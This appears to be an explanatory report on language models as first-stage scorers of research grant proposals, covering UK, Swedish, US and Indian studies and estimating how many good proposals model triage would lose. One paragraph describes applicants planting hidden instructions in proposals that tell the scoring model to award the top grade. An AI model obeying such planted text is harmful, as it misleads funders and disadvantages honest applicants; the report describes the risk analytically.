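# Language models as first-stage reviewers of research proposals, and how applicants can game them

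## How proposals are reviewed and where a language model can enter

Public and charitable funders choose research mainly by peer review. Specialists judge written proposals, and funders spend the budget on the ones rated highest. Reading proposals takes time and the number of applications has grown, so some funders now run proposals through a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions about a document and write prose about it) before any expert sees them. The model may score a proposal, summarise it or mark it for rejection. Deciding which proposals get full expert review is called triage, and turning one down before any outside expert has reviewed it is called desk rejection. The model may screen out research that experts would have funded, and applicants who know that a model comes first may find ways to raise its score without improving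 their research. Both concerns apply to large public agencies and to the much smaller funds for alignment research (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), where a few grantmakers decide on every application.

### From submission to the funding line

The UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the social science arm of the national funding body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), runs fairly typical competitions. *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) describes the steps used between 2013 and 2018. An applicant submits a case for support, a justification of the budget and some shorter statements. Staff make initial checks to remove ineligible applications, then approach about five academics in the hope of getting three usable reviews. Each reviewer grades the proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). Case officers read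 every review and can set one aside, for instance because its text does not match its score, according to ESRC's *Peer review process*. The council usually rejects proposals whose grades average below 4.5, though staff send a few of these on anyway.

Applicants who get past this point may write a two-page reply to the reviewers, and the proposal goes to a panel of 15 to 20 people. Two panel members read the whole file and rate it on a ten-point scale. The proposals they rate highest go to the other members, who meet, decide which are fundable and rank them. A smaller group then makes awards based on the ranked list and the available budget. The funding line is the place on the list where the money runs out. Of the proposals with reviewer scores, 21% won funding.

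Reviewers score individual proposals by invitation, while panellists compare many proposals in one competition and have the reviewers' scores in front of them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, follows a similar order. A few assigned reviewers score every application, and the weakest are dropped before the panel meets. Triage therefore predates language models, but a model could move it earlier, before any expert has read the applications.

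### Where a model can act

Between the staff checks and the outside reviews, a model could reject the weakest proposals outright, or it could rank the proposals so that staff look closely at the lowest-ranked ones and decide for themselves. It could also write one of the three reviews. Once the reviews are in, it could summarise them for the panel, which researchers call meta-reviewing. *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*, an announcement from KMi, the Open University institute taking part, describes a UKRI-funded project that is testing models for triage, as a third reviewer and as a meta-reviewer, along with specialised models that each score one criterion, such as originality.

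If a model wrongly rejects a proposal before review, no expert sees it and the funder has no score that would expose the mistake. If a model writes the third review, two humans also review the proposal, but a single review can still greatly affect the outcome. Jerrim and de Vries looked at proposals with two strong reviews from independent reviewers. Of these, 54% won funding when the third review was also strong and came from a reviewer the applicant had nominated, compared with 27% when it was weak and came from another independent reviewer.

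Language models tend to give nearly all proposals similar, high scores, a pattern known as score compression. The ESRC already has a similar problem with its nominated human reviewers, 59% of whom gave the top grade, compared with 17% of independent reviewers. Jerrim and de Vries found no sign that panels discounted the nominated reviewers' scores. A language model that scored this generously as a third reviewer would lift some weak proposals over the 4.5 bar unless the funder rescaled its scores first.

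Advice to funders so far favours using AI for early, clerical tasks. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (Innovation Research Caucus, 2025), a review written for UKRI, supports AI for pre-screening and classifying applications but opposes it for peer review or final decisions. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook produced with 13 funders, reports that existing uses mostly prepare for or support peer review, such as matching reviewers to proposals or checking eligibility. It suggests that the division of labour in which staff do administration and peers assess content might still mark the limit of legitimate use. Desk rejection on grounds of quality is hard to reconcile with that division, because it judges content at the administrative stage. UKRI is testing first-stage triage without a language model, in which its own staff can desk-reject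 proposals (UKRI, *Improving the funding service*).

### How a model produces a score

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a simple procedure for scoring proposals, used on past applications to the ESRC and to UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council. The model gets a system prompt, a standing instruction that tells it to act as an expert reviewer and lists the funder's published criteria: the quality and importance of the idea, the feasibility of the method, the team, the costs and the ethics. A second message contains the scoring scale, with a sentence describing each grade from 1 to 6, followed by the text of the proposal. The model must write an assessment before giving a score, which can be fractional.

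A single score from a language model is unreliable, because the model generates text partly at random and may give the same proposal a 4 now and a 5 later. Thelwall and colleagues therefore combined a long and a short version of the criteria with five slightly different wordings of the request, and averaged the scores from all ten combinations. Averaging can also separate proposals that would tie on a single run. For example, four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, which puts a proposal slightly above one that scored 4 every time. The models were open-weight, so a funder can run them on its own machines and keep confidential proposals there. The researchers gave the models no examples of scored proposals and only the vision and approach sections of each application, so the models had to judge teams and budgets from whatever those sections mentioned.

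Because the model reads the proposal, the applicant writes much of the model's input and can exploit this in two ways. The first is a hidden instruction (also called prompt injection), which is text placed in the document to steer the model, such as an order to award the top grade, usually where human readers will not see it. The second is writing for the model, which means editing the proposal in ways that look legitimate and raise the model's score without improving the research.

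An older technique for triage is the classifier, which the Spanish foundation la Caixa has used to pre-screen applications. The funder labels its past proposals with their outcomes and trains a model to predict the outcome from the text. The output is in effect an estimate of how much a new proposal resembles those that succeeded before. This ties the model to the standards the funder has actually applied, which a prompt can only describe. But training requires a large archive that includes rejected proposals. Newman-Griffis and colleagues also warn that such a model will probably do badly on radically new ideas or unusual combinations of disciplines, and that it can carry forward any bias in the old decisions. A prompted language model needs no archive, so a new funder could use one immediately, but its preferences come from general training that the funder did not choose and cannot easily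 inspect.

### Measuring a model against reviewers

Suppose five proposals have been through full review, and the funder counts an average score of 4.5 or more as fundable. Two different models then score the same five proposals. All the numbers here are invented.

| Proposal | Reviewers' average (rank) | Model X (rank) | Model Y (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7 (1) | 4.9 (2) | 4.8 (3) |
| B | 5.3 (2) | 5.0 (1) | 5.0 (1) |
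| C | 5.0 (3) | 4.6 (5) | 4.9 (2) |
| D | 4.0 (4) | 4.8 (3) | 4.6 (5) |
| E | 3.3 (5) | 4.7 (4) | 4.7 (4) |

Both models compress their scores into the range 4.6 to 5.0, so a cutoff at 4.5 would reject no proposals. The order may still be informative, so researchers usually compare rankings with a rank correlation. The most common one, Spearman's rho, squares the difference between each proposal's two ranks and adds up the squares. With n proposals and a sum of S, rho is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)). It is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For model X the squared differences are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. For model Y they are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which also sum to 8, so rho is the same.

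If the funder drops the two lowest-ranked proposals without review, model Y removes D and E, which the reviewers also thought unfundable. Model X removes C and E, and C is a false rejection, a proposal cut in triage that full review would have judged fundable. Recall is the share of fundable proposals that survive triage, so model Y has a recall of 3 out of 3 and model X of 2 out of 3. Their rank correlations are the same because rho gives the same weight to a swap at the top of the list as to a swap across the cut, though only a swap across the cut loses an applicant a grant. In a live competition, recall is much harder to observe than in this table, because the funder finds its false rejections only if it sends some of the rejected proposals to full review anyway.

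### Why there is no correct answer

The example treats the reviewers' averages as the truth because nothing better is available. Thelwall and colleagues object that judging proposals by whether the projects succeed punishes sound ideas that fail for reasons outside the researchers' control, such as a vaccine abandoned over unexpected side effects. Outcomes also exist only for funded projects, so they cannot show what a rejected proposal would have achieved. Even among funded projects, scores and later results can be only weakly related. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang and colleagues (2016) examined 102,740 funded NIH grants and found that the review scores did little to separate the more productive from the less productive.

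That leaves expert opinion, and experts disagree. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement on quality. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier explains that each reviewer was consistent but converted the number of weaknesses into a score in their own way.

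Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that all 25 applications had won funding, which puts them in roughly the top 18%. Proposals that are all good differ little, so reviewers have little difference to agree about. People who have since cited the result as proof that peer review is arbitrary therefore go too far. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues estimated the correlation between two reviewers of the same application at 0.34. The estimate fell to zero when they kept only the best-rated applications and these made up less than about 69% of the sample.

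Averaging several reviews gives a more reliable score. If two reviewers correlate at r, the average of n reviews has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where reliability is the share of the average's variation that comes from real differences between proposals. With r at 0.34 and three reviewers, this gives a respectable 0.61. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) estimated only 0.2 for three reviewers, and twelve reviewers to reach 0.5. They had 412 scientists re-review 48 NIH proposals. NIH eventually funded all 48, half of them only after revision, so the same narrowing of range probably explains part of the gap.

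Jerrim and de Vries analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 ESRC proposals, including unsuccessful ones, and the correlation between reviewers was still only about 0.2. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) drew on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found values between 0.18 and 0.29, so a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application for good reliability. Little of the disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues. Most of it was specific to the application or unexplained, and some may be healthy, since reviewers with different expertise ought to notice different things. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement in an EU research programme, even before the reviewers had met to settle on a joint score.

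Reviewer noise also limits how closely any model can match reviewers' scores. If individual reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.43. Even a judge who knew the true merit of every proposal would then correlate with that average at only about 0.65, the square root of 0.43, provided that the reviewers' errors are independent. So a model's low correlation with reviewers is partly due to reviewer noise, but nobody can say exactly how much.

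Triage depends less on average reviewer agreement across all proposals than on agreement near the bottom, where the evidence is a little better. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, set a hypothetical funding cutoff and checked whether pairs of reviewers placed an application on the same side of it. They found that 81 to 82% of pairs agreed on poor applications, compared with 33 to 35% on the top-scoring ones. The gap is partly due to the high cutoff, since most scores fall below it whoever gives them. Erosheva and colleagues also found that reviewers' agreement on scores drops to about zero within the weakest 45% of NIH applications. Reviewers can apparently tell that a proposal belongs in the lower part of the pile without agreeing on its rank there, so a funder that wants to cut the bottom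 fifth has to set its cutoff in the range where reviewers disagree about ranking.

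## Model scores compared with experts' scores on past proposals

The most direct way to test whether a model can sort proposals is to run it on old ones that experts have already scored, then compare the two rankings. Few researchers have done this, because funders keep proposals and reviews confidential. The largest test so far is one that Thelwall and colleagues published in September 2026. UKRI gave them 2,267 proposals from four open calls in 2023, two at the ESRC and two at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), along with the reviewers' and panellists' scores.

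The proposals stayed inside a secure computing environment controlled by UKRI. It had no internet connection, so commercial models such as ChatGPT could not be used, and the largest open-weight models need specialist hardware. The researchers therefore ran six smaller open-weight models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. The other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, each had 32 billion parameters and were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each Gemma model scored every proposal ten times. The reasoning models were slower, so each scored every proposal only five times.

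Gemma 3 27B's scores came closest to the experts'. The smallest Gemma did much worse. The two reasoning models also did consistently worse, though their scores were averaged over half as many runs.

### Scores bunched near the top

On the reviewers' scale of 1 to 6, Gemma 3 27B gave higher scores than the reviewers did in every call, and its scores varied far less. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are around their mean.

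| Call | Proposals | Reviewers' mean score | Gemma 3 27B's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, first | 524 | 4.37 (0.82) | 4.70 (0.29) |
| EPSRC, second | 709 | 4.34 (0.87) | 4.73 (0.31) |
| ESRC, first | 282 | 4.27 (0.81) | 4.61 (0.35) |
| ESRC, second | 752 | 4.09 (0.83) | 4.86 (0.25) |

The spread of the model's scores is roughly a third of that of the reviewers' scores. If scores in the second ESRC call follow a bell curve, about 70% of the reviewers' scores fall below the 4.5 cutoff that the ESRC has used in the past, but only about 7% of the model's do.

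The model also rated that call highest of the four, although the reviewers rated it lowest. UKRI supplied only that call's proposals as plain text. The researchers had to extract the text of the others from PDF files, and the cleaner text may have earned higher scores.

The wording of the prompt also affects how high the scores are. On the same proposals from the first ESRC call, the mean score was 4.82 with the long version of the assessment criteria and 4.41 with the short version. A funder that used a fixed cutoff score would therefore have to reset it whenever it edited its prompt.

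Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared only rankings. Compression makes rankings unreliable too, because small random differences between runs can reorder proposals with similar scores.

Models can also score generously outside research funding. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, had a model from the Qwen family score 35 applications to a nonprofit grant programme. Its scores were on average 0.57 points higher than those of the programme's own reviewers on a five-point scale.

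### How closely the rankings agreed

Gemma 3 27B agreed with individual reviewers less than they agreed with each other. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers of the same proposal, and the model's figure was lower in all four calls. Its rank correlation with the reviewers' average scores was higher, at 0.26, but this isn't comparable to the 0.24 between reviewers, because any judge with some skill will agree better with an average of several reviews than with a single, noisier one.

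| Call | Model and a reviewer | Two reviewers | Model and a panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC, first | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC, second | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC, first | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC, second | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how useful the model would be as one of three reviewers. Suppose every proposal has a consensus score, the average it would get from an unlimited number of reviewers. If reviewers' errors are independent, one reviewer's correlation with the consensus is the square root of 0.242, or about 0.49. Dividing the model's correlation with a single reviewer, 0.186, by 0.49 gives its correlation with the consensus, 0.38.

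The average of two reviewers' scores correlates with the consensus at 0.62. Adding a third human reviewer raises the correlation to 0.70. Adding the model instead raises it to 0.66, provided the funder first rescales the model's scores to the same spread as a reviewer's. The model therefore adds about half as much as a third human reviewer would. Without rescaling it would add less, because its scores vary a third as much as a reviewer's and would have about a third of the influence on the ranking.

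The estimate assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the reviewers'. If both overrate fashionable topics or fluent writing, the reviewers' consensus contains the same error, and matching it makes the model look better than it is.

Thelwall and colleagues also used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 across the four calls. They calculated from this that a funder using the model to pick the better of two proposals would make the same choice as the reviewers 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

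The model's scores matched panellists' scores less closely, with a correlation of 0.14 with a single panellist's scores, compared with 0.38 between panellists. Part of this gap exists because panellists have all seen the same reviews, which the model had not, and because they score only shortlisted proposals, which differ less in quality. In the first ESRC call, panellists' scores averaged 8.15 out of 10 with a standard deviation of only 0.46, and the model's correlation with two of the three sets of panellist scores was close to zero.

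The narrow range can't explain the whole gap, though, because it also affects panellists' agreement with each other. For triage, the comparison with reviewers matters more, because a model would score the full range of proposals before anyone had reviewed them.

Thelwall and colleagues consider their correlations conservative, because the model received only two sections of each proposal while the reviewers could read all of it. The final panel scores, on which UKRI based its awards, were unavailable, so the researchers compared the model's scores with earlier expert opinions rather than with the funding decisions.

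Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might use such scores to find the weakest proposals and desk-reject them quickly, but they report only correlations, not recall.

### What the model responds to

Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, ran a smaller test on one of the best-known datasets in peer review research, which consists of 1994 applications for postdoctoral fellowships at the Swedish Medical Research Council. The applications are available because Swedish law gives the public access to official documents. Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used them in a 1997 *Nature* paper to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive the same scores from reviewers.

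The researchers scanned 142 printed applications, corrected the text by hand, translated the Swedish ones into English and removed personal information. Six open-weight models then scored each application from 0 to 4 on the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence. The prompt gave the year as 1994 so that the models would not mark down ideas for being out of date. Each model scored every application five times.

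Gemma 3 27B again did best, with a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' average scores when it received only the title and summary. Thelwall and colleagues report a correlation of 0.24 when it received the full text. With 142 applications, a correlation of this size has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the other models did no better with the full text either. The correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.12 for DeepSeek R1 32B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for Magistral Small, and stayed at 0.25 for Qwen 3.

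A reviewer should judge a proposal better from the full text than from its summary, because the full text contains most of the method. The models probably respond to features visible in a summary, such as the topic, the type of study and the way the applicant presents it. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". Such guesses can still be useful for ranking, since some topics and designs tend to earn better scores, but they offer little protection against a proposal with an attractive summary and an unsound method. The result also makes it less certain that the missing sections hurt the model much in the UK test.

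The average correlation was 0.34 between two models' scores and 0.22 between a model's scores and the experts'. The models seem to share preferences that the experts lack. Averaging several models cannot remove a preference they all have, and in the Swedish test it improved agreement with the experts only slightly. For comparison, two separate panels had scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62. That figure is uncertain because it comes from so few applications, and panels agree more than individuals do because each panel's score combines several opinions.

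Human reviewers also had information the models lacked. Swedish medical research was a small community, and reviewers may have known an applicant's reputation or laboratory. The models may have had an advantage too, if their training data included the outcomes, for example in CVs that mention the fellowship. Sandström and Thelwall consider this unlikely because language models rarely get basic facts right even about highly cited articles.

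The Swedish data also show the weakness of treating experts' scores as the right answer. If the reviewers favoured men, a model that reproduced their scores exactly would favour men too. A model that judged only the anonymous text might agree with them less because it was fairer, but the correlation alone would not show whether that was the reason. The University of Sheffield's page for the UK project, *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, lists the effects of model scores on equality and diversity as a question to investigate, but Thelwall and colleagues' paper does not report results on them.

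### Where agreement was higher

The highest correlations come from proposals for time on a scientific instrument. The Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which produces neutron beams for studying materials, receives 500 to 600 proposals in each of its roughly two cycles a year. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, rank past proposals for three of the facility's instruments within each of 20 cycles. The laboratory sent the text only to providers that promised to retain no data, which suggests that confidentiality does not always rule out commercial models.

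The language model compared every pair of proposals and named a winner, instead of scoring each one. This takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N proposals, so 40 proposals need 780. The researchers then ranked the proposals with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking contestants by their wins and losses. It gives each proposal a strength s, assumes that proposal i beats proposal j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j), and finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Score compression cannot occur because the language model never has to choose a number.

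The correlation between the model's ranking and the human ranking varied between about 0.2 and 0.8 from cycle to cycle and centred on about 0.6. An instrument typically received 30 to 50 proposals per cycle. With so few, chance alone would spread the correlations from roughly 0.4 to 0.8 even if the true correlation were always 0.6, so the wide range is weak evidence that the model matched the experts better in some cycles than in others.

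Pairwise comparison may account for some of the improvement over the UK result, but the task was also easier in several ways. The proposals were two pages long, so the model could take in everything the reviewers saw. All the proposals in a ranking were for the same instrument, which makes them easier to compare than proposals from across social science. The prompt told the model to assume that instrument scientists had already checked feasibility, so it had to judge only scientific merit. No one has run the pairwise method on the UK proposals, so how much each factor contributed is unknown.

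Two choices in the analysis also push the figures upwards. The researchers used the model's ranking to break ties in the human scores, and the human scores to break ties in the model's ranking. The usual practice is to give tied items the same rank. They report that the correlation reached at least 0.5 after they removed the 10% of proposals on which the model and the humans disagreed most, but removing the largest disagreements will raise any correlation.

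Ding and colleagues also tested the rankings against publications, a measure other than the reviewers' opinions. Among accepted proposals, they measured how high each ranking placed the ones that later led to publications, on a scale where 1 is best. The model scored 0.48 and the humans 0.47 for one instrument, and 0.54 and 0.51 for another. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, so neither ranking appears to have predicted publications among the accepted proposals. This is a better reading than their conclusion that the model is no worse than the reviewers at finding productive proposals.

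Each comparison by the model cost about half a cent, compared with an estimated $55 for one human review. Ranking 30 proposals with the model would cost about $2.

Varapaev and colleagues also found better agreement on their 35 nonprofit applications than the UK study did. Their system breaks the funder's criteria into 228 small checks, such as whether the budget matches the planned activities. It gives the model the relevant parts of the application for each check and combines the answers into a score. That score correlated at 0.41 with individual reviewers' scores from the original competition, with an uncertainty range of 0.19 to 0.60. Nonprofit applications probably suit such checks better than research proposals, because a checklist can cover budgets and target groups more easily than originality.

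The funder later had reviewers assess the same applications again after reading the model's draft. The correlation was 0.61, but this was for scores on single criteria rather than whole applications, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.41. On the criteria that applied to every application, agreement rose for two (from 0.28 to 0.66 for the focus on results, and from 0.32 to 0.50 for the budget) and barely changed for the other two. Either the drafts drew reviewers' attention to things they had missed, or the reviewers moved their scores towards the model's. The study does not show which explanation is right, but a funder that measures a model's accuracy against reviewers who have already seen its output will probably overestimate that accuracy.

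### Sorting proposals into yes and no

Some funders may want a yes-or-no decision rather than a ranking. In *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) used 959 proposals to a national programme in India to compare a language model with a much older method, which searches each proposal for words from hand-made lists that match the programme's priorities. A committee had already sent 323 of the proposals to peer review and rejected the rest.

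| | Keyword method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals kept | 370 | 244 |
| Of these, passed by the committee | 255 | 148 |
| Passed by the committee but cut | 68 | 175 |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |

The model cut more than half of the proposals that the committee wanted to send to peer review, partly because it kept fewer proposals overall. Recall usually improves when a screen keeps more. But even if the model had kept another 126 proposals, to match the keyword method's total, and had been right about them as often as before, its recall would have been only about 69%.

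This is evidence against one setup more than against language models. The researchers do not name the model or give the prompt. The model read only each proposal's objectives and answered yes or no, without giving a score that would let the funder choose a looser cutoff. The researchers also added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain phrases, and those rules may account for some of the lost proposals. The keyword lists may have had an advantage, since the researchers do not describe testing the finished lists on a separate set of proposals. If they refined the lists on the same 959 proposals, 79% is too optimistic.

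The screen also judged whether a proposal fitted the call, which favoured policy research over technology. A keyword list can capture fit far more easily than quality. Recall here is measured against the proposals that the committee sent on to peer review, so it does not show how many eventual winners the model would have lost. The study does show that a funder should try a simple method before assuming that a language model will do better.

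Studies without real rejected proposals are a poor substitute for studies that have them. *AstroReview* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system that used Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) and read only abstracts recognised successful Hubble Space Telescope proposals with 87% accuracy. Rejected proposals are confidential, so the researchers made their own by deleting and shuffling sentences in successful abstracts and replacing details with vague phrases. The system rejected only 47% of these.

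A version with one simulated reviewer approved 80% of the original abstracts and rejected 58% of the damaged ones. Adding more simulated reviewers, a summary review and a final check made the system approve more of both kinds, and its average accuracy on the two kinds fell from 69% to 67%. Wang and colleagues point out that a damaged abstract may still describe a good idea, and that only proposals rejected by a real committee would give a meaningful test.

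### Stronger commercial models

No published study appears to have compared the scores of a leading 2026 model with expert scores on research proposals that applicants actually submitted. The UK and Swedish tests used models far smaller than the best commercial ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a fast, cheap model from 2025.

The closest evidence on stronger models concerns conference abstracts. Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Abstract Evaluation Tasks*, had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 160 abstracts for a research meeting at a children's hospital in Ohio. Two of the hospital's senior researchers scored each abstract on the same seven criteria. The models scored ten abstracts at a time so that they could compare the abstracts with one another.

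On a five-point scale, Gemini's scores averaged 0.42 points above the human scores and ChatGPT's averaged 0.24 above, while Claude's average matched the human average. All three models' scores still fell in a narrow range, though score compression was milder here.

Agreement with the human reviewers on the overall score was 0.50 for ChatGPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.38 for Gemini. These figures aren't directly comparable with the UK result because they are intraclass correlations for an average of raters, which run higher than the correlation between individual raters. Reversing the averaging formula, for either two or three raters, reduces the ChatGPT and Claude figures to roughly 0.25 to 0.38. That is somewhat above Gemma's 0.19 with single UK reviewers, though on a different and much shorter kind of document.

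The models did best at judging whether an abstract reported its results clearly, where agreement was 0.56 to 0.62. They did worst at judging the importance of the work, where ChatGPT and Claude reached about 0.3 and Gemini scored zero. This is discouraging for grant review, because a proposal has few results to report and its importance is a large part of what reviewers judge.

*FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that writes grant proposals, and uses three recent models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to grade them. All the proposals were machine-written, on ten topics in computing. The three judges largely agreed, and all of them, including GPT-5.5, gave their lowest marks to the proposals GPT-5.5 had written.

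Experienced applicants and reviewers also graded the proposals, and the researchers report that their marks agreed closely with the model's. However, the researchers compared average marks for each criterion, such as feasibility or writing. Two judges can give the same average marks and still rank the proposals in completely different orders, so this agreement does not show that the model could pick the same proposals as an expert.

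In the UK test, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the average of three reviews. Reviewer noise would still allow a correlation of about 0.70, so stronger models could improve on this considerably, but it is uncertain whether larger models would. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier work in which medium-sized open-weight models scored academic documents nearly as well as large commercial ones, though that work did not involve grant proposals and predates the models of late 2026.

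## How many good proposals a model's cut would lose

A funder that plans to reject the lowest-ranked proposals before anyone reads them needs to know how many good ones it would lose. Thelwall and colleagues' correlations are enough for a rough estimate. The calculation is this report's own, and nobody has checked it against a real competition. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) similarly links a selection procedure's error rate to the agreement between its raters.

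### From agreement to losses

Assume, as before, that every score combines the reviewers' consensus, called the shared judgement here, with an error unrelated to anyone else's. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average proposal,

score = ρ × shared judgement + √(1 − ρ²) × error

where ρ is the correlation between the score and the shared judgement. The UK figures gave a ρ of 0.38 for the model, 0.49 for one reviewer and 0.70 for the mean of three reviewers.

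Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that the funder most wants the tenth of proposals with the highest shared judgement. A typical proposal in this top tenth is 1.75 standard deviations above average. The model's scores for such proposals average 0.38 × 1.75, or 0.66, standard deviations above its overall mean, with a spread of 0.93. The model's lowest fifth starts 0.84 below its mean, so the proposal would have to score 1.50 lower than expected to land there. That is 1.6 times the spread and happens about 5% of the time. Repeating this calculation for the whole top tenth and for other cuts gives the share of the best proposals that each kind of triage loses.

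| Share cut | Language model | One reviewer | Mean of three reviewers | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 2% | 1% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| Lowest 20% | 5% | 3% | 0.3% | 20% |
| Lowest 30% | 10% | 6% | 1% | 30% |
| Lowest 50% | 24% | 17% | 5% | 50% |

With 1,000 proposals, cutting the 200 the model ranks lowest would lose about 5 of the best 100, and cutting the lowest 500 would lose about 24. The estimate is fairly stable across the four calls in the UK data. From call to call, the model's ρ ranges from 0.36 to 0.40, and cutting a fifth of the proposals would lose 4.9% to 5.9% of the best tenth.

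NIH panels usually discuss only the better half of applications, according to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, and choose that half by the average of three reviewers' preliminary scores. On the UK figures, a cut made that way loses about 5% of the top tenth of proposals, while a model making the same cut alone would lose more than four times as many.

A funder cannot observe the shared judgement, so in a trial it would use its own reviews to identify false rejections. If it funds the fifth of proposals with the best average score from three reviewers, cutting the fifth that the model ranks lowest would remove about 11% of the proposals the funder would have chosen, a recall of 89%. That loss is about double the 5% in the table, partly because the top fifth includes weaker proposals than the top tenth, and partly because some proposals reach the top fifth through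 lucky reviews, which don't affect the model's ranking.

The result in India was poor largely because the cut was so deep. A model screened out 715 of 959 proposals and lost 54% of those the committee wanted. With the UK inputs, a cut that deep would lose about 65% of the proposals that three reviewers placed in the top third. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the Indian screen tested whether proposals fit the call, not how good they were.

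### What full review loses anyway

Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that screening out a good proposal is worse than passing a weak one, because experts can still reject the weak proposal but nobody reconsiders the good one. This is clearly true for the rejected applicant, whose work gets no assessment at all. The argument is weaker when applied to the quality of the whole funded portfolio, because three reviewers also reject many good proposals and pass many weak ones.

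If a funder gives grants to the fifth of proposals with the highest average review scores, 31% of the best tenth miss out even with no model involved. Three new reviewers scoring the same proposals would fund about 43% of the original winners again. Counting both winners who would lose and losers who would win, 23% of all decisions would change. Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj, in *Silicon Reviewers*, put this figure at a quarter, so the amount of noise in the calculation is realistic.

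The fair test of triage therefore compares how many of the top tenth of proposals eventually win grants under triage with how many win under other ways of saving the same reviewing effort. The table assumes that the funder always awards grants to a fifth of all applicants.

| Procedure | Reviews needed | Top tenth funded |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviews for every proposal | 100% | 69% |
| Model cuts lowest fifth, three reviews for the rest | 80% | 69% |
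| Random cut of a fifth, three reviews for the rest | 80% | 61% |
| Model cuts lowest third, three reviews for the rest | 67% | 68% |
| Two reviews for every proposal | 67% | 62% |
| Two reviews and a model score for every proposal | 67% | 66% |
| Model cuts lowest half, three reviews for the rest | 50% | 64% |

When the model cuts a fifth of the proposals, about as many of the best 100 win funding as without the cut. About 4 of the best 100 would have won but never reach a reviewer. However, the cut also removes weaker proposals that would have won through lucky reviews, and their grants go to others, including about 4 more of the best 100. Even cutting half the pool with the model does slightly better than giving every proposal two reviews, and it uses fewer reviews. This is the strongest argument for model triage, but it depends heavily on the model's errors being unrelated to the reviewers'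 errors.

### The model as an extra reviewer

If the model scores every proposal alongside three reviewers, the correlation of the combined score with the shared judgement rises from 0.70 to 0.73. Adding a fourth human reviewer instead would raise it to 0.75. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes an NIH simulation that put the ideal number of reviewers at four, and adds that smaller funders may struggle to find even two. A model would give these funders a little over half the gain from a fourth reviewer, at almost no cost.

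If the model replaces one of the three reviewers, the correlation falls to 0.67. Both figures assume that the funder puts the model's scores on the reviewers' scale and gives them about two-thirds of a reviewer's weight. The exact weight matters little, since either giving the model equal weight or using its raw, compressed scores yields about 0.66.

### Where the assumptions could fail

*k-Rater Reliability* (2022) notes that the formula for averaging reviewers strictly applies to intraclass correlations, but the UK figures are rank correlations. The mismatch has little effect. Converting the UK figures to ordinary correlations under the bell-curve assumption moves the model's ρ from 0.38 to 0.39.

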